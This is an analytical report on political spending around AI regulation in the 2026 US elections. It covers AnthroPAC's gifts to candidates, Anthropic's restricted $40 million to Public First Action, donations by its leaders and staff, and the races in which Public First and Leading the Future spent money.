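However, the legal limit cannot fully explain the $3,500 gifts. It applies to each election separately, so AnthroPAC could have given some of these candidates another $3,500 for a second election. Senators who are not up until 2028, for example, could have taken money for both the primary and the general election. AnthroPAC also gave $3,500 to several leadership PACs, which could have accepted $5,000. It seems to have made $3,500 its standard maximum gift.

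AnthroPAC more clearly chose to stay below the limit when giving to party committees. It made all four of its party gifts before October 3, while it could still give each committee $44,300. Each gift was for $15,000, the cap for established PACs, although AnthroPAC was not yet legally one.

The total for James Risch, the Idaho Republican who chairs the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, does not fit the pattern of the other 80. Transformer shows $7,500 for Risch across two filings, $500 more than a new committee could give for a primary and a general election together. The total could be lawful if part of the money came after October 3, when a higher limit could apply, and each part was within the limit for its own election. It could also be a reporting error or an entry that the tracker counted twice.

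AnthroPAC's reports for 2027 will be a better test of whether the law or the board limited its largest gifts to $3,500. AnthroPAC can now give $5,000, so a rise to that amount would mean the law had been the limit.

### Obernolte, Davis and Ricketts

AnthroPAC gave Obernolte its standard top amount even though Leading the Future, which could be seen as Anthropic's opponent, also backed him and Public First's leader had criticized his draft law.

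There are two plausible reasons for the gift to Obernolte. He was writing the most detailed AI bill in the House, and Anthropic, which would have to obey any resulting law, may have wanted to talk to him whatever the bill said. Anthropic also may not have disliked the draft very much, since it paired preemption with binding federal duties. The gift alone doesn't show which reason mattered more, but the first is more likely because Lieu, who was more skeptical of preemption, received the same sum, as did many members with no special role in AI policy.

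Don Davis, a North Carolina Democrat, is the reverse case. Leading the Future backed his Republican opponent, and AnthroPAC gave Davis $1,250. AnthroPAC's donation seems to have been routine rather than a response to Leading the Future, since four other House Democrats received the same amount. AnthroPAC had also given $15,000 to the NRCC, which works to defeat Democrats like Davis.

AnthroPAC also gave to incumbents of both parties in other seats that the opposing party hoped to win. Republicans Tom Barrett of Michigan and Zach Nunn of Iowa received $2,500 each. Democrats Marcy Kaptur of Ohio and Gabe Vasquez of New Mexico received $1,500 and $1,250, respectively.

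AnthroPAC's contributions were small compared with super PAC spending. It gave Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, $2,000, while the Public First network spent about $274,000 supporting him. AnthroPAC's average gift was $2,448. CNBC figures republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu work out to about $1.1 million per candidate for the two largest AI committees by the end of June.

The gifts were small even as a share of the money that members of Congress take from PACs. The typical House member took $898,300 from PACs between 2021 and 2026, or about $300,000 per two-year cycle, according to contributions.fyi's *Who funds your member of Congress?* A $3,500 gift adds roughly 1% to that. A gift of that size is unlikely to change any member's vote, but a company can more realistically hope that it helps its lobbyists be heard.

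### What the same employees did with their own money

Anthropic's staff also gave directly to candidates, and their choices were very different from AnthroPAC's. By Transformer's count, they gave $263,000 to Alex Bores in New York, $202,199 to Scott Wiener in California and $191,863 to Manny Rutinel in Colorado, all Democrats seeking a first term in Congress. AnthroPAC gave nothing to any of the three. Together they received about $657,000 from staff, more than three times what AnthroPAC gave to all 81 of its candidates.

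Many of the people who gave to these three also gave AnthroPAC the maximum. In effect, they were trying to elect particular candidates with their own gifts while paying through AnthroPAC for relations with sitting members of Congress, more than half of them Republicans. Transformer tracks only recipients with some connection to AI, so its figures do not show everything the employees gave or prove that the staff as a whole lean toward one party.

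Company PACs have good reasons not to back newcomers, so AnthroPAC's caution is ordinary. A gift to a challenger can offend the incumbent, who usually wins, and a gift in an open primary can offend a rival who goes on to win. Anthropic has described its wider political work in similar terms. In October it announced a program to advise presidential candidates ahead of 2028, and *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026) quotes its aim of reaching "every serious candidate and elected official, in both parties".

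### How it compares with other technology companies' PACs

The Washington Examiner pointed out that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had connected PACs before Anthropic did. Those committees also collect money from employees and give to both parties. AnthroPAC is conventional in its legal form and choice of recipients.

AnthroPAC is still small by the standards of large companies. The smallest total in the FEC's *Top 50 Corporate PACs by Contributions to Candidates and Other Committees* for 2025 was $621,800, from the car rental company Enterprise. AnthroPAC's $321,750 is about half of that. Some technology companies gave much more in less time. In the first six months of 2025, SpaceX's PAC gave $737,500 and Dell's gave $735,500, according to the FEC's *Top 50 PACs by Contributions to Candidates and Other Committees*.

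The comparison is a little unfair to AnthroPAC, which started from nothing in April, so its October figures cover only about six months. On the other hand, 2026 was an election year and 2025 was not, and candidates generally ask for more money as a vote approaches. AnthroPAC could grow quickly. It would pass Enterprise's total if about 125 employees gave the maximum, and 51 gave that much in its first six months.

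Companies commonly split their political giving evenly between the parties, but PACs generally do not. According to contributions.fyi, labor unions' PACs gave 85% of their money to Democrats between 2021 and 2026, and the energy industry's PACs gave 67% to Republicans. Unions and oil companies can usually tell which party will support their interests. Both parties were divided on AI regulation, so an AI company had less reason to pick one.

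The Washington Examiner's list of companies with PACs does not include OpenAI, but the list gives only examples, so OpenAI may still have had one. The best-known political money connected with OpenAI came through its president's support for Leading the Future rather than through a company PAC.

For Anthropic, too, AnthroPAC was the smallest part of its political spending. The PAC's gifts through mid-October equaled about a sixth of what the company spent on lobbying in the second quarter, and less than 1% of the $40 million the company had given Public First Action by July (Anthropic, 2026).

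## What did Anthropic and its leaders give outside AnthroPAC?

Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit Public First Action on the condition that none of it went toward electing anyone. Chief executive Dario Amodei and five colleagues personally gave $3.15 million in a single quarter to a super PAC tied to the nonprofit, and that money could be used for campaigns.

### Two gifts of $20 million

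Anthropic (2026) announced the first $20 million on February 12, saying the money would support public education about AI and promote safeguards. The company endorsed the group's positions on transparency, preemption and chip exports, as well as targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. It explained that "vast resources" had gone to political organizations on the other side. The announcement included no limit on using the money in elections.

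News organizations mistook the gift for campaign money. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the company would spend the sum "to back U.S. political candidates who support regulating the AI industry." Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) wrongly called the recipient a super PAC. Anthropic's wording made these mistakes easy because it presented the gift as a response to groups that spend heavily on elections.

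Anthropic gave the second $20 million on July 21. In February it had stressed transparency, but in July it called transparency alone "insufficient" because models were improving so quickly, and pointed to its own Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. It now wanted governments to verify companies' safety claims, fine companies for unsafe practices, and be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Anthropic said it was trying to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate" (Axios, 2026).

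### How the condition came to light

The public learned of the restriction two months after the first gift, and only because a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the federal ban on political contributions by government contractors. Anthropic had held a Pentagon contract. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, a spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections." Neither the company nor Public First Action had disclosed this before, even though several articles had assumed the opposite.

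The contractor ban is a plausible reason for the restriction. It would also help explain why Anthropic's election money came from people rather than the company, since a contractor's executives and staff may give their own money, either directly or through its connected PAC. The spokesperson instead cited the nonprofit's mission to educate the public, and both reasons could be true.

Anthropic also described the condition differently over time. The April statement covered only federal elections, which would have allowed spending on state races. Reuters had reported in February that Public First Action was backing Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator running for governor of Tennessee. By July, Anthropic said that neither gift could be used to influence an election for "federal, state, or local office." The April wording may have been shorthand, or the company may have tightened the terms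 later.

Transformer argued that the confusion probably helped Public First Action, because politicians and donors thought a very rich company was paying for campaign ads. The group therefore looked like a match for Leading the Future without having to spend the money. This is plausible for the first two months. But the group did not depend on the mistake, because it kept raising money after the correction. On June 30 it told Axios that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days.

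The condition leaves a gray area even if it is strictly observed. Public First Action ran ads saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking voters to call and urge him to stand firm on AI safeguards. Transformer notes that tax law does not necessarily treat such an ad as political activity, because it does not tell anyone how to vote. The ad could still help Gottheimer win. Whether Anthropic's money could pay for an ad like this depends on how the gift agreement defines influencing an election.

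### Did the gifts free other money for campaigns?

Critics of restricted gifts object that money is interchangeable. Suppose a nonprofit has $20 million from other donors and plans to spend half on public education and half on campaigns. If a company then gives it $20 million for education only, the nonprofit can move all of the other donors' money into campaigns. Campaign spending rises from $10 million to $20 million, even though none of the company's money goes to campaigns. The gift can free only the money the nonprofit would otherwise have spent on education, so it would free nothing if the nonprofit had planned to spend everything on campaigns.

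Anthropic's restricted gifts could also let Public First Action spend up to $20 million more on campaigns because of how tax rules limit a 501(c)(4)'s election work. People usually read the limit as less than half of the group's total spending. About $60 million of the $80 million that Public First Action announced in June came from donors other than Anthropic. If the group had only that $60 million and spent it all, it could put just under $30 million into campaigns. Anthropic's $40 million would raise total spending to $100 million and the limit to just under $50 million, all of which could come from the other donors' money.

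That is an upper limit. Transformer warns that the group might have to stay well below half, and the $80 million may include money its super PACs raised. The limit had not mattered by the end of June. The network had spent about $20 million on elections by then, according to the CNBC analysis republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, and Public First Action could have paid for that much without Anthropic.

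The main reply to the objection is that the super PACs had other donors. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) supports this for the network's lead super PAC. Between April and June the committee raised $3,410,150, nearly all of it from eight individuals and none from Anthropic or the nonprofit. However, six of the eight worked at Anthropic and gave 93% of the money, while the other two worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The reply is correct about the company's own money, but it does little to show that the campaigns were independent of Anthropic.

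Citation Needed's *Public First*, a tracker page on the network, lists a $1 million transfer from the nonprofit, Public First Action, to the lead super PAC on February 24, twelve days after Anthropic announced its first gift. The timing looks suspicious but does not show that anyone broke the condition. The group's leader, Brad Carson, said that month that it had raised nearly $50 million, so it probably had plenty of unrestricted money. Transformer later asked whether Carson's figure referred to the nonprofit or the super PACs, and a spokesperson did not answer.

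Public filings can show who gave directly to a super PAC, but trackers can present this information confusingly. Citation Needed lists $3,154,900 under "Anthropic PBC", but all of it came from personal gifts by people who work there. The same page describes the company as the network's chief funder. If the $80 million figure is accurate, Anthropic's two gifts would make up at most about 40% of the network's money.

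Filings do not identify Public First Action's other donors, some of whom may also work at Anthropic, or show how much the group would have spent on campaigns without the company's help. The gifts probably freed some money for campaigns, since the group had to pay for lobbying, polling and education anyway, but nobody outside the group can say how much.

### What Anthropic's leaders gave personally

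Amodei gave Public First's super PAC $1 million on May 4. Unlike the company's gifts, this money could pay for campaigns for or against candidates, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) pointed out. Five colleagues also gave in June: Peter Lofgren ($999,900), Shauna Kravec ($500,000), Jan Leike ($400,000), Nicholas Joseph ($250,000) and Adam Jermyn ($5,000).

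Shultz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* that Brown, another co-founder, had given $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Republican senators. His only earlier federal gifts were $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016 and donations to two Democratic House candidates, $250 in 2021 and $2,900 in 2022, according to Shultz (2026) in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*. Brown's wife, Michelle Valentine, started giving to Republicans in April 2026, while Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon.

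Shultz sees a "conveniently timed rebrand," and the timing supports that reading. Brown had become one of Anthropic's main contacts with the White House, and the couple had bought a house in Washington and told people privately that they were allies of the Republican Party. Brown may instead have simply changed political views, and donation records cannot rule that out. Either way, $250,000 was a small share of Brown's wealth. Shultz cites an estimate of $15.5 billion, which makes the gift equivalent to $1.60 from someone with $100,000.

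The Senate Leadership Fund works to elect a Republican majority, regardless of its candidates' views on AI. Amodei gave to a network that chooses candidates in both parties based on those views. The founders' donations therefore do not follow a single electoral strategy, although good relations with Republicans and support for AI safeguards could both benefit the company.

Other employees also split their donations. Transformer counts 18 gifts worth $63,000 from Anthropic staff to Mallory McMorrow and 11 worth $28,600 to Abdul El-Sayed, who were competing for the Democratic Senate nomination in Michigan.

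### Gifts in state races

A dozen Anthropic employees gave Xavier Becerra about $470,000 in the last weeks of California's primary for governor, according to Paviour's *Anthropic employees donate $470K to Xavier Becerra in California primary's final weeks*. Each probably gave the maximum California allowed from one person to a candidate for governor, $39,200 per election, since twelve gifts of that size total $470,400. Federal law would have limited the same twelve people to a combined $42,000 for a federal candidate's primary.

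Governors matter a great deal to AI companies because they can block or weaken state AI laws. California's Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the state's first attempt at a frontier safety law, and New York's Kathy Hochul weakened the RAISE Act before signing it. Employees who wanted stronger state laws had good reason to care who became governor, but that may not be why these employees chose Becerra.

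*Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) found that staff had given to candidates and political committees while lawmakers considered new AI safety rules. Anthropic had backed a bill in the state.

Anthropic staff also gave to Blackburn in Tennessee. Shultz reports that several of their gifts arrived in the same week in late June, when Blackburn faced a close primary, which suggests a fundraiser or some other coordination. Brown's $5,300 arrived on September 7, a month after Blackburn won the nomination, when the general election looked safe. Like many of AnthroPAC's gifts, it seems meant more to build a relationship than to affect the result. Shultz connects it to Blackburn's support for data centers, but Blackburn had also opposed a congressional effort to bar states from passing AI laws, a position Anthropic shared. Brown also appears to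 have given $25,000 to Project Red TX, which recruits Republicans for local offices in Texas, although the donor form lists the giver's occupation only as "engineer."

The table compares these sums with AnthroPAC's.

| Who gave | Amount | To whom | Could it pay for campaigning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from company funds | $40 million (February and July) | Public First Action | No, by the terms of the gifts |
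| Amodei and five colleagues | $3,154,900 (April to June) | Public First's lead super PAC | Yes |
| A dozen employees | About $470,000 (before the June primary) | Becerra, for governor of California | Yes |
| Employees, through AnthroPAC | $403,937 raised (by October 14) | Mostly members of Congress and party committees | Yes |
| Brown | $250,000 (reported in October) | Senate Leadership Fund | Yes |

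Amodei's single gift was about two and a half times the total AnthroPAC had raised by mid-October. The twelve people who gave to Becerra also gave more in one primary than all of AnthroPAC's donors had given the committee.

### Would the rules Anthropic supports help Anthropic?

White House adviser David Sacks has accused Anthropic of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states." 404 Media linked the remark to the company's support for SB 53, California's frontier safety law. According to Citation Needed, critics also accuse Anthropic of promoting policies that would benefit its business.

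A safety law could burden smaller companies more because much of its cost is fixed. A company has to write a plan, hire evaluators and report incidents whatever its size. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.05% for one with $10 billion. A law also costs less for a company that already does what it requires. Anthropic published safety plans and tested its models for catastrophic risks before SB 53 passed, so the law required little new from it.

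The best evidence for the charge, though, is Anthropic's policies toward China. In its July statement, Anthropic called for tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and for action against distillation attacks, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers without permission. Both would slow Chinese developers, whose cheaper models compete with Anthropic's, and neither would harm Anthropic much. The company cites national security, a reason that many people with no stake in the company also find persuasive. But its commercial interest and its stated principles both favor these measures, so its support is weak evidence of its motives.

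The charge is weaker for domestic safety rules. In its February statement, Anthropic answered that "effective AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less," and that transparency rules should apply only to the developers of the most powerful models. The laws it supported largely fit this position because they spare startups. Compliance costs would burden a company just over SB 53's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue more than Anthropic, but OpenAI, Google and Meta could easily afford them.

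Anthropic's request for a power to block dangerous models is harder to explain as self-interest. Such a power would apply first to whichever company had the most capable model, and Anthropic argued for it by citing its own model's capabilities. The company could lose sales during a delay, and competitors would have time to catch up. The request was also riskier than asking for a strict rule with no chance of passing, since senators from both parties were negotiating a similar power by September.

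Anthropic's record on earlier bills could reflect a desire for only low-cost rules or for workable ones. According to Fortune, it gave SB 1047 only tentative support in 2024, after legislators had amended the bill. A year later, KQED reported, it was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. But in 2026 Anthropic asked for more than was in either SB 53 or its own February announcement, which a desire for only low-cost rules does not explain.

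Competitors' reactions do not settle whether Anthropic was sincere. Adam Kovacevich, who leads the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, argued to Fortune that Leading the Future's founders created it in direct response to Anthropic. That suggests the founders expected state rules to hurt them, but they would have expected this either way. OpenAI's decision in September to lobby for mandatory national safety requirements is more informative, because Anthropic's largest rival would have had little reason to ask for such rules if they mainly helped Anthropic and hurt its rivals.

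## What is the Public First network, and where did it spend?

Public First was the largest group that campaigned for stronger AI regulation in 2026. Its super PACs reported $26.4 million in independent expenditures across 14 House and Senate races. More than half of that, $15 million, supported Alex Bores, who lost the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. In the other 13 races, the network spent more than twice as much supporting Republicans as supporting Democrats. Four of the Republicans it helped to nominate lost in November.

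### One nonprofit and three super PACs

Former Representatives Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, lead the network. They announced it in November 2025, and *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* reports that their first fundraising goal was $50 million. The parent organization is the nonprofit Public First Action. According to Citation Needed, Carson also runs the network's super PAC for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Stewart runs the one for Republicans, Defending Our Values PAC.

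The third super PAC, the bipartisan Public First PAC, collects money and passes it on. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows it had raised $4.91 million by September 30 but had made no independent expenditures. It sent $4.05 million to Jobs and Democracy and $300,000 to Defending Our Values. Donors who care about AI rules but not about party can give to this PAC and let its leaders decide how to divide the money.

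Most of the network's campaign money came from donors the public cannot identify. By the end of September, Public First Action had given the three super PACs about $24.3 million, more than 80% of what they had received, excluding transfers among themselves. Anthropic, the nonprofit's only publicly known donor, had barred the use of its gifts in elections, so other donors must have supplied that money. In a CNBC interview republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, Carson said those donors include employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, but did not name any.

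Individuals who gave directly to the super PACs, and whose names are therefore public, contributed about $4.3 million, including roughly $3.4 million from Anthropic employees. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the company, gave $600,000, split among all three committees. The largest donor outside Anthropic was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000. Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind gave $250,000. Todor Markov, who works at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, gave $100,000, although Meta was funding committees that support light regulation.

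### How it picked candidates, and why from both parties

Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reported in February that Public First Action planned to send a questionnaire to candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and attorney general. The questions covered transparency, child protection, effects on jobs, national security risks, whistleblower protections, and how federal and state governments should share responsibility for AI. The group also wanted to make AI a normal campaign topic. A questionnaire can help with that even when the group spends nothing on a race, because campaigns have to settle on a position to answer it.

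The network's early spending suggests that it also looked for close primaries. After the first votes in March, Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* noted that Leading the Future had backed candidates who won comfortably, while Public First had put its money "where they might actually tip the scales." Advertising can change minds more easily in primaries than in November because turnout is low, the candidates share a party label, and many voters know little about any of them.

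The network had practical reasons to back both parties. Republicans controlled Congress during the campaign and were writing the proposals to preempt state AI laws, so a group that funded only Democrats would have had little influence over them. An AI bill would also need votes from both parties to pass the Senate. Gage (2026) sums up the network's view as "both parties have to own the issue" in *The AI Factions*, a guide to the groups fighting over AI policy.

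The super PACs spent about $7 million supporting Republicans and $17.9 million supporting Democrats, but all but $2.9 million of the Democratic spending supported Bores. In most of the country, the network spent mainly in Republican primaries, even though its totals look heavily Democratic.

### North Carolina and the Texas runoffs

Jobs and Democracy spent $1.62 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee in North Carolina's 4th District, more than it spent on anyone except Bores. Foushee won the March primary narrowly, so the money may well have mattered, but the result alone does not show that it did.

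In Texas, where a candidate needs more than half the vote to win a primary outright, all three of the network's candidates went to runoffs on May 26 and won. The Democrat was Colin Allred, a former Dallas congressman running against a sitting member, Julie Johnson. The Republicans were Carlos De La Cruz, in a district around San Antonio, and Alexandra Mealer, in east Harris County. By mid-March the network had spent about $860,000 on the three, according to figures in The Texas Tribune. The total reached about $2.9 million, including $98,042 against Mealer's rival, Briscoe Cain, so the network spent most of the money after the first round.

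Defending Our Values followed the same plan in Alabama and Florida. It spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques in Alabama's 2nd District. In Florida's 25th, it spent $857,000 supporting Scott Singer and $740,000 attacking Daniel Franzese, a competitor for the nomination. Republicans had redrawn the Alabama district and the Texas map in their favor, so their nominees there seemed likely to win the general election.

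That calculation failed in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. The network had spent about $5 million to help Marques, Singer, De La Cruz and Mealer win their primaries, but all four lost in November. Singer lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported.

The super PAC seems to have spent little to support its nominees in the last weeks of the campaign. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) shows total spending of $7.77 million by September 30, and independent expenditures for the whole cycle were $7.88 million.

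The table gives the main races apart from New York's 12th, with Transformer's spending figures as of December 1.

| Candidate and race | Network's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valerie Foushee (D), North Carolina 4th | $1.62 million for | Won a close primary |
| Carlos De La Cruz (R), Texas 35th | $1.49 million for | Won the runoff, lost in November |
| Scott Singer (R), Florida 25th | $857,426 for, $740,265 against Franzese | Won the primary, lost in November |
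| Alexandra Mealer (R), Texas 9th | $904,612 for, $98,042 against Cain | Won the runoff, lost in November |
| Rhett Marques (R), Alabama 2nd | $959,908 for | Won the primary, lost in November |
| Gabe Evans (R), Colorado 8th | $599,445 against | Lost to Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Brian Poindexter (D), Ohio 7th | $570,204 for | Won |
| Colin Allred (D), Dallas area | $399,676 for | Won the runoff |
| Bob Brooks (D), Pennsylvania 7th | $263,250 for | Won |
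| Pete Ricketts (R), Nebraska Senate | $262,625 for | Won |

Another $2.6 million supported three more Republicans: Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, Kevin Hern, who ran for the Senate in Oklahoma, and John Cowan.

Public First celebrated the November results anyway, calling them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). That was a fair description of Leading the Future's results, but most of the Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost.

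### $15 million for a dozen Republicans

In July the network launched a $15 million campaign for a dozen Republicans already in Congress. Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* reported that Public First Action would begin with more than $7 million in ads featuring Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida. The others were to follow within a month. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, the group chose members who had backed tighter control over semiconductors and other sensitive technology, or who had resisted preemption. Some of the money was for polling conservative voters on AI.

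Unlike the spending in the primaries, the ads about Hawley could not have been meant to win an election in 2026, because he was not on the ballot. They seem intended to reward him for taking a position that party leaders disliked, and to show other Republicans that someone would defend them if they did the same. Stewart addressed the campaign to his own party, saying "Republicans know better" in response to AI companies' claim that every guardrail is an attack on innovation.

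The ads also came from the nonprofit. None of the four lawmakers appears among the candidates for whom the network's super PACs reported spending.

### Miller against Poindexter in Ohio

Ohio's 7th District was one of the few competitive general-election races in which the network spent money. Jobs and Democracy spent $570,204 supporting Brian Poindexter, the Democratic challenger to Representative Max Miller. The race drew national attention to AI political spending in September, and Houghtaling (2026) asked in *What All the AI Spending in This Ohio District Race Is Really About* what super PACs "backed by AI giant Anthropic" wanted.

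Describing Jobs and Democracy as "backed by Anthropic" is only partly accurate. Anthropic's staff paid for some of its work, mostly through the lead super PAC, but about three-quarters of its money came from the nonprofit's donors. Nobody outside the group knows who those donors are, so their motives are harder to judge than Anthropic's.

Poindexter won. The national swing toward Democrats probably helped, and local anger about data centers may have too. Gage counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers nationwide, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The industry lost all but one of the 41.

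The network made similar bets in Colorado and Pennsylvania. Its general-election spending in these three states was at most $1.4 million, or about 5% of the super PACs' independent spending. Shortly before the vote, Sledge calculated the same share for AI super PACs overall. Public First therefore put much less money into the fight for control of Congress than the attention to Ohio suggested. Carson had told CNBC in July that the group planned to spend in 50 to 60 races, but its super PACs reported spending in only 14. Counting the nonprofit's ads and state races would raise that number, though probably not to 50.

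### The $63 million claim

Public First says that it spent more than $63 million, about $37 million more than its super PACs' independent expenditures. Transformer's tracker relies on FEC filings, which omit much of what a nonprofit does, so the difference does not mean that the claim is false or that the super PACs broke disclosure rules.

The super PACs' own staff and running costs account for little of the gap. By the end of September, their payments outside the network were only about $1.5 million more than the independent expenditures. The July campaign for Republicans could account for up to $15 million more, if the group spent all the money it announced. That would leave roughly $20 million for everything else the nonprofit did, including polling, lobbying, salaries, ads about state politicians, and earlier issue ads such as one praising Senator Marsha Blackburn's AI and child safety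 bills.

Double counting is a less flattering explanation. The nonprofit gave the super PACs about $24 million, which they then spent. If Public First added up the spending of all four organizations without subtracting these transfers, it counted that money twice, and the true total would be nearer $40 million. The public figures fit either explanation. The $26.4 million is the only part that outsiders can check against a list of candidates, so it is the better number to compare with other super PACs, but it understates the network's total political spending.

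### Secret donors and thin records

Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue, yet it does not disclose who funds its campaigns. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticized this in April, when the nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to its super PACs. That sum had more than quadrupled by the end of September. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit with undisclosed donors, but Transformer noted that its super PACs named their funders.

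Public First Action told Transformer that its policy is not to comment on donors. Cohen, the Berkeley researcher, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard." It is standard in Washington, but that is a weak defense for a group that asks AI companies to do more than is standard. Some donors may have good reasons for secrecy, especially if they work for companies that oppose the network, but employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave to its super PACs under their own names.

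Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) goes further and objects to both networks. The center, a watchdog group, counts Anthropic among a small group of AI companies and executives that gave over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits to elect candidates who would advance their policies. The center overlooks the condition on Anthropic's gifts, but its main worry, that a few very rich donors can decide who can run a viable campaign, applies to Public First as much as to its rival. Foushee's opponents had to compete with $1.62 million from a committee that most voters had never heard of.

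The other main complaint is that the network backed people who had shown little interest in regulating AI. Transformer found that Allred and Mealer had hardly any public record on the subject when the super PACs began supporting them. A representative replied that both had expressed "strong views" in private. Voters cannot check private assurances, which are also hard to enforce once a candidate wins.

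Allred's later statements supported the network's judgment. His website called for a federal framework that does not preempt state rules and for export controls on chips. De La Cruz also favored export controls and better security at AI labs. The choice of Mealer is much harder to defend. She told The Texas Tribune that she wanted "clear, uniform regulations across the country" and would help write President Trump's AI framework into law. That framework calls for preempting state laws on AI development, which Public First opposes unless Congress adopts adequate safeguards. The group may have valued Mealer's support for some safeguards, or wanted a friendly Republican in a seat it expected the party to win.

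Some people who share the network's goals also disliked its strategy. In a comment under Transformer's article, the newsletter One Thousand Means accused the network of funding Trump-aligned conservatives who had no real commitment to AI safety, and of alienating the left by entering divisive Democratic primaries.

### Guardrails Alliance and other allies

Two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future. Its supporters include union members, AI safety researchers and progressives. Gage lists the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors among its backers, alongside employees of AI companies. The group also advertises support from current and former OpenAI staff and from John O'Farrell, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which is Leading the Future's main funder.

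Guardrails had less than $400,000 in its super PAC at the end of June, according to Axios. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Guardrails had raised $11.7 million between the super PAC and a linked nonprofit by mid-October. Guardrails entered the Bores primary late, with $285,000, and then concentrated on the general election.

Guardrails tried to make candidates afraid to accept the AI industry's help, whereas Public First tried to build support in both parties. Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, two Republicans whom Leading the Future had supported, lost after Guardrails spent against them. So did three other candidates it opposed: Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio; Jay Feely, a Republican House candidate in Arizona; and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles.

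The Gomez race is more interesting than the others because Gomez is a Democrat, so a good year for Democrats cannot explain the defeat. Guardrails also drew criticism from within its own party over the race. The campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus said Gomez had fought for AI safeguards, and Curi reports that some Democrats feared the group's attacks could help elect Republicans who were less inclined to regulate. Shaunna Thomas, who leads Guardrails, said that Republican leaders were at odds with most Americans on AI and that Democrats should take up the issue "boldly."

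Tomorrow Together also worked against Republicans. Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, lead the group, which backs candidates who want to regulate AI and data centers. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together's side won all six races the group entered. One of the losers was Representative Tom Barrett of Michigan, who had received $2,500 from AnthroPAC, Anthropic's own committee. The people paying to defeat him wanted stronger AI rules, and some of them worked at AI companies.

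Two smaller groups worked more closely alongside Public First. You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, spent $977,000 supporting Manny Rutinel in the Colorado primary, according to White. Public First then attacked Rutinel's Republican opponent. Dream NYC, with donors from Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street, supported Bores.

Individual donors also contributed. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. He did not want a repeat of 2024, when crypto money influenced most candidates' positions, and he gave to Democrats and Republicans who seemed willing to take AI risks seriously.

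Together these groups spent more on congressional races than the super PACs favoring light regulation, which had more money. Gage, using Transformer's data, counts $44.4 million in independent expenditures by super PACs favoring stronger regulation as of November 6, against $27.9 million by those favoring light regulation. Public First spent about $26 million of the $44.4 million, and its allies spent the remaining $18 million or so. Much of the allies' spending came from groups that did not share Public First's interest in electing Republicans.

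## What are Leading the Future and its allies, and where did they spend?

Leading the Future was the first and richest AI election network of the 2026 cycle. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, their venture capital firm, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave it $75 million, nearly all the money its super PACs had raised by July. It did well in the early primaries, mostly by backing Republicans in safe seats. In the fall it stayed out of almost every competitive race, and it ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

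### Who founded it and who paid

The network launched in August 2025 with a reported $100 million. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported that it aimed to defeat candidates who favored stricter rules. Its leaders are Zac Moffatt, a Republican who ran digital operations for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and heads a Republican consulting firm, and Josh Vlasto, a Democrat who worked for Chuck Schumer and former New York governor Andrew Cuomo. Fortune reported that the network would begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. The first three are the states that now have frontier safety laws.

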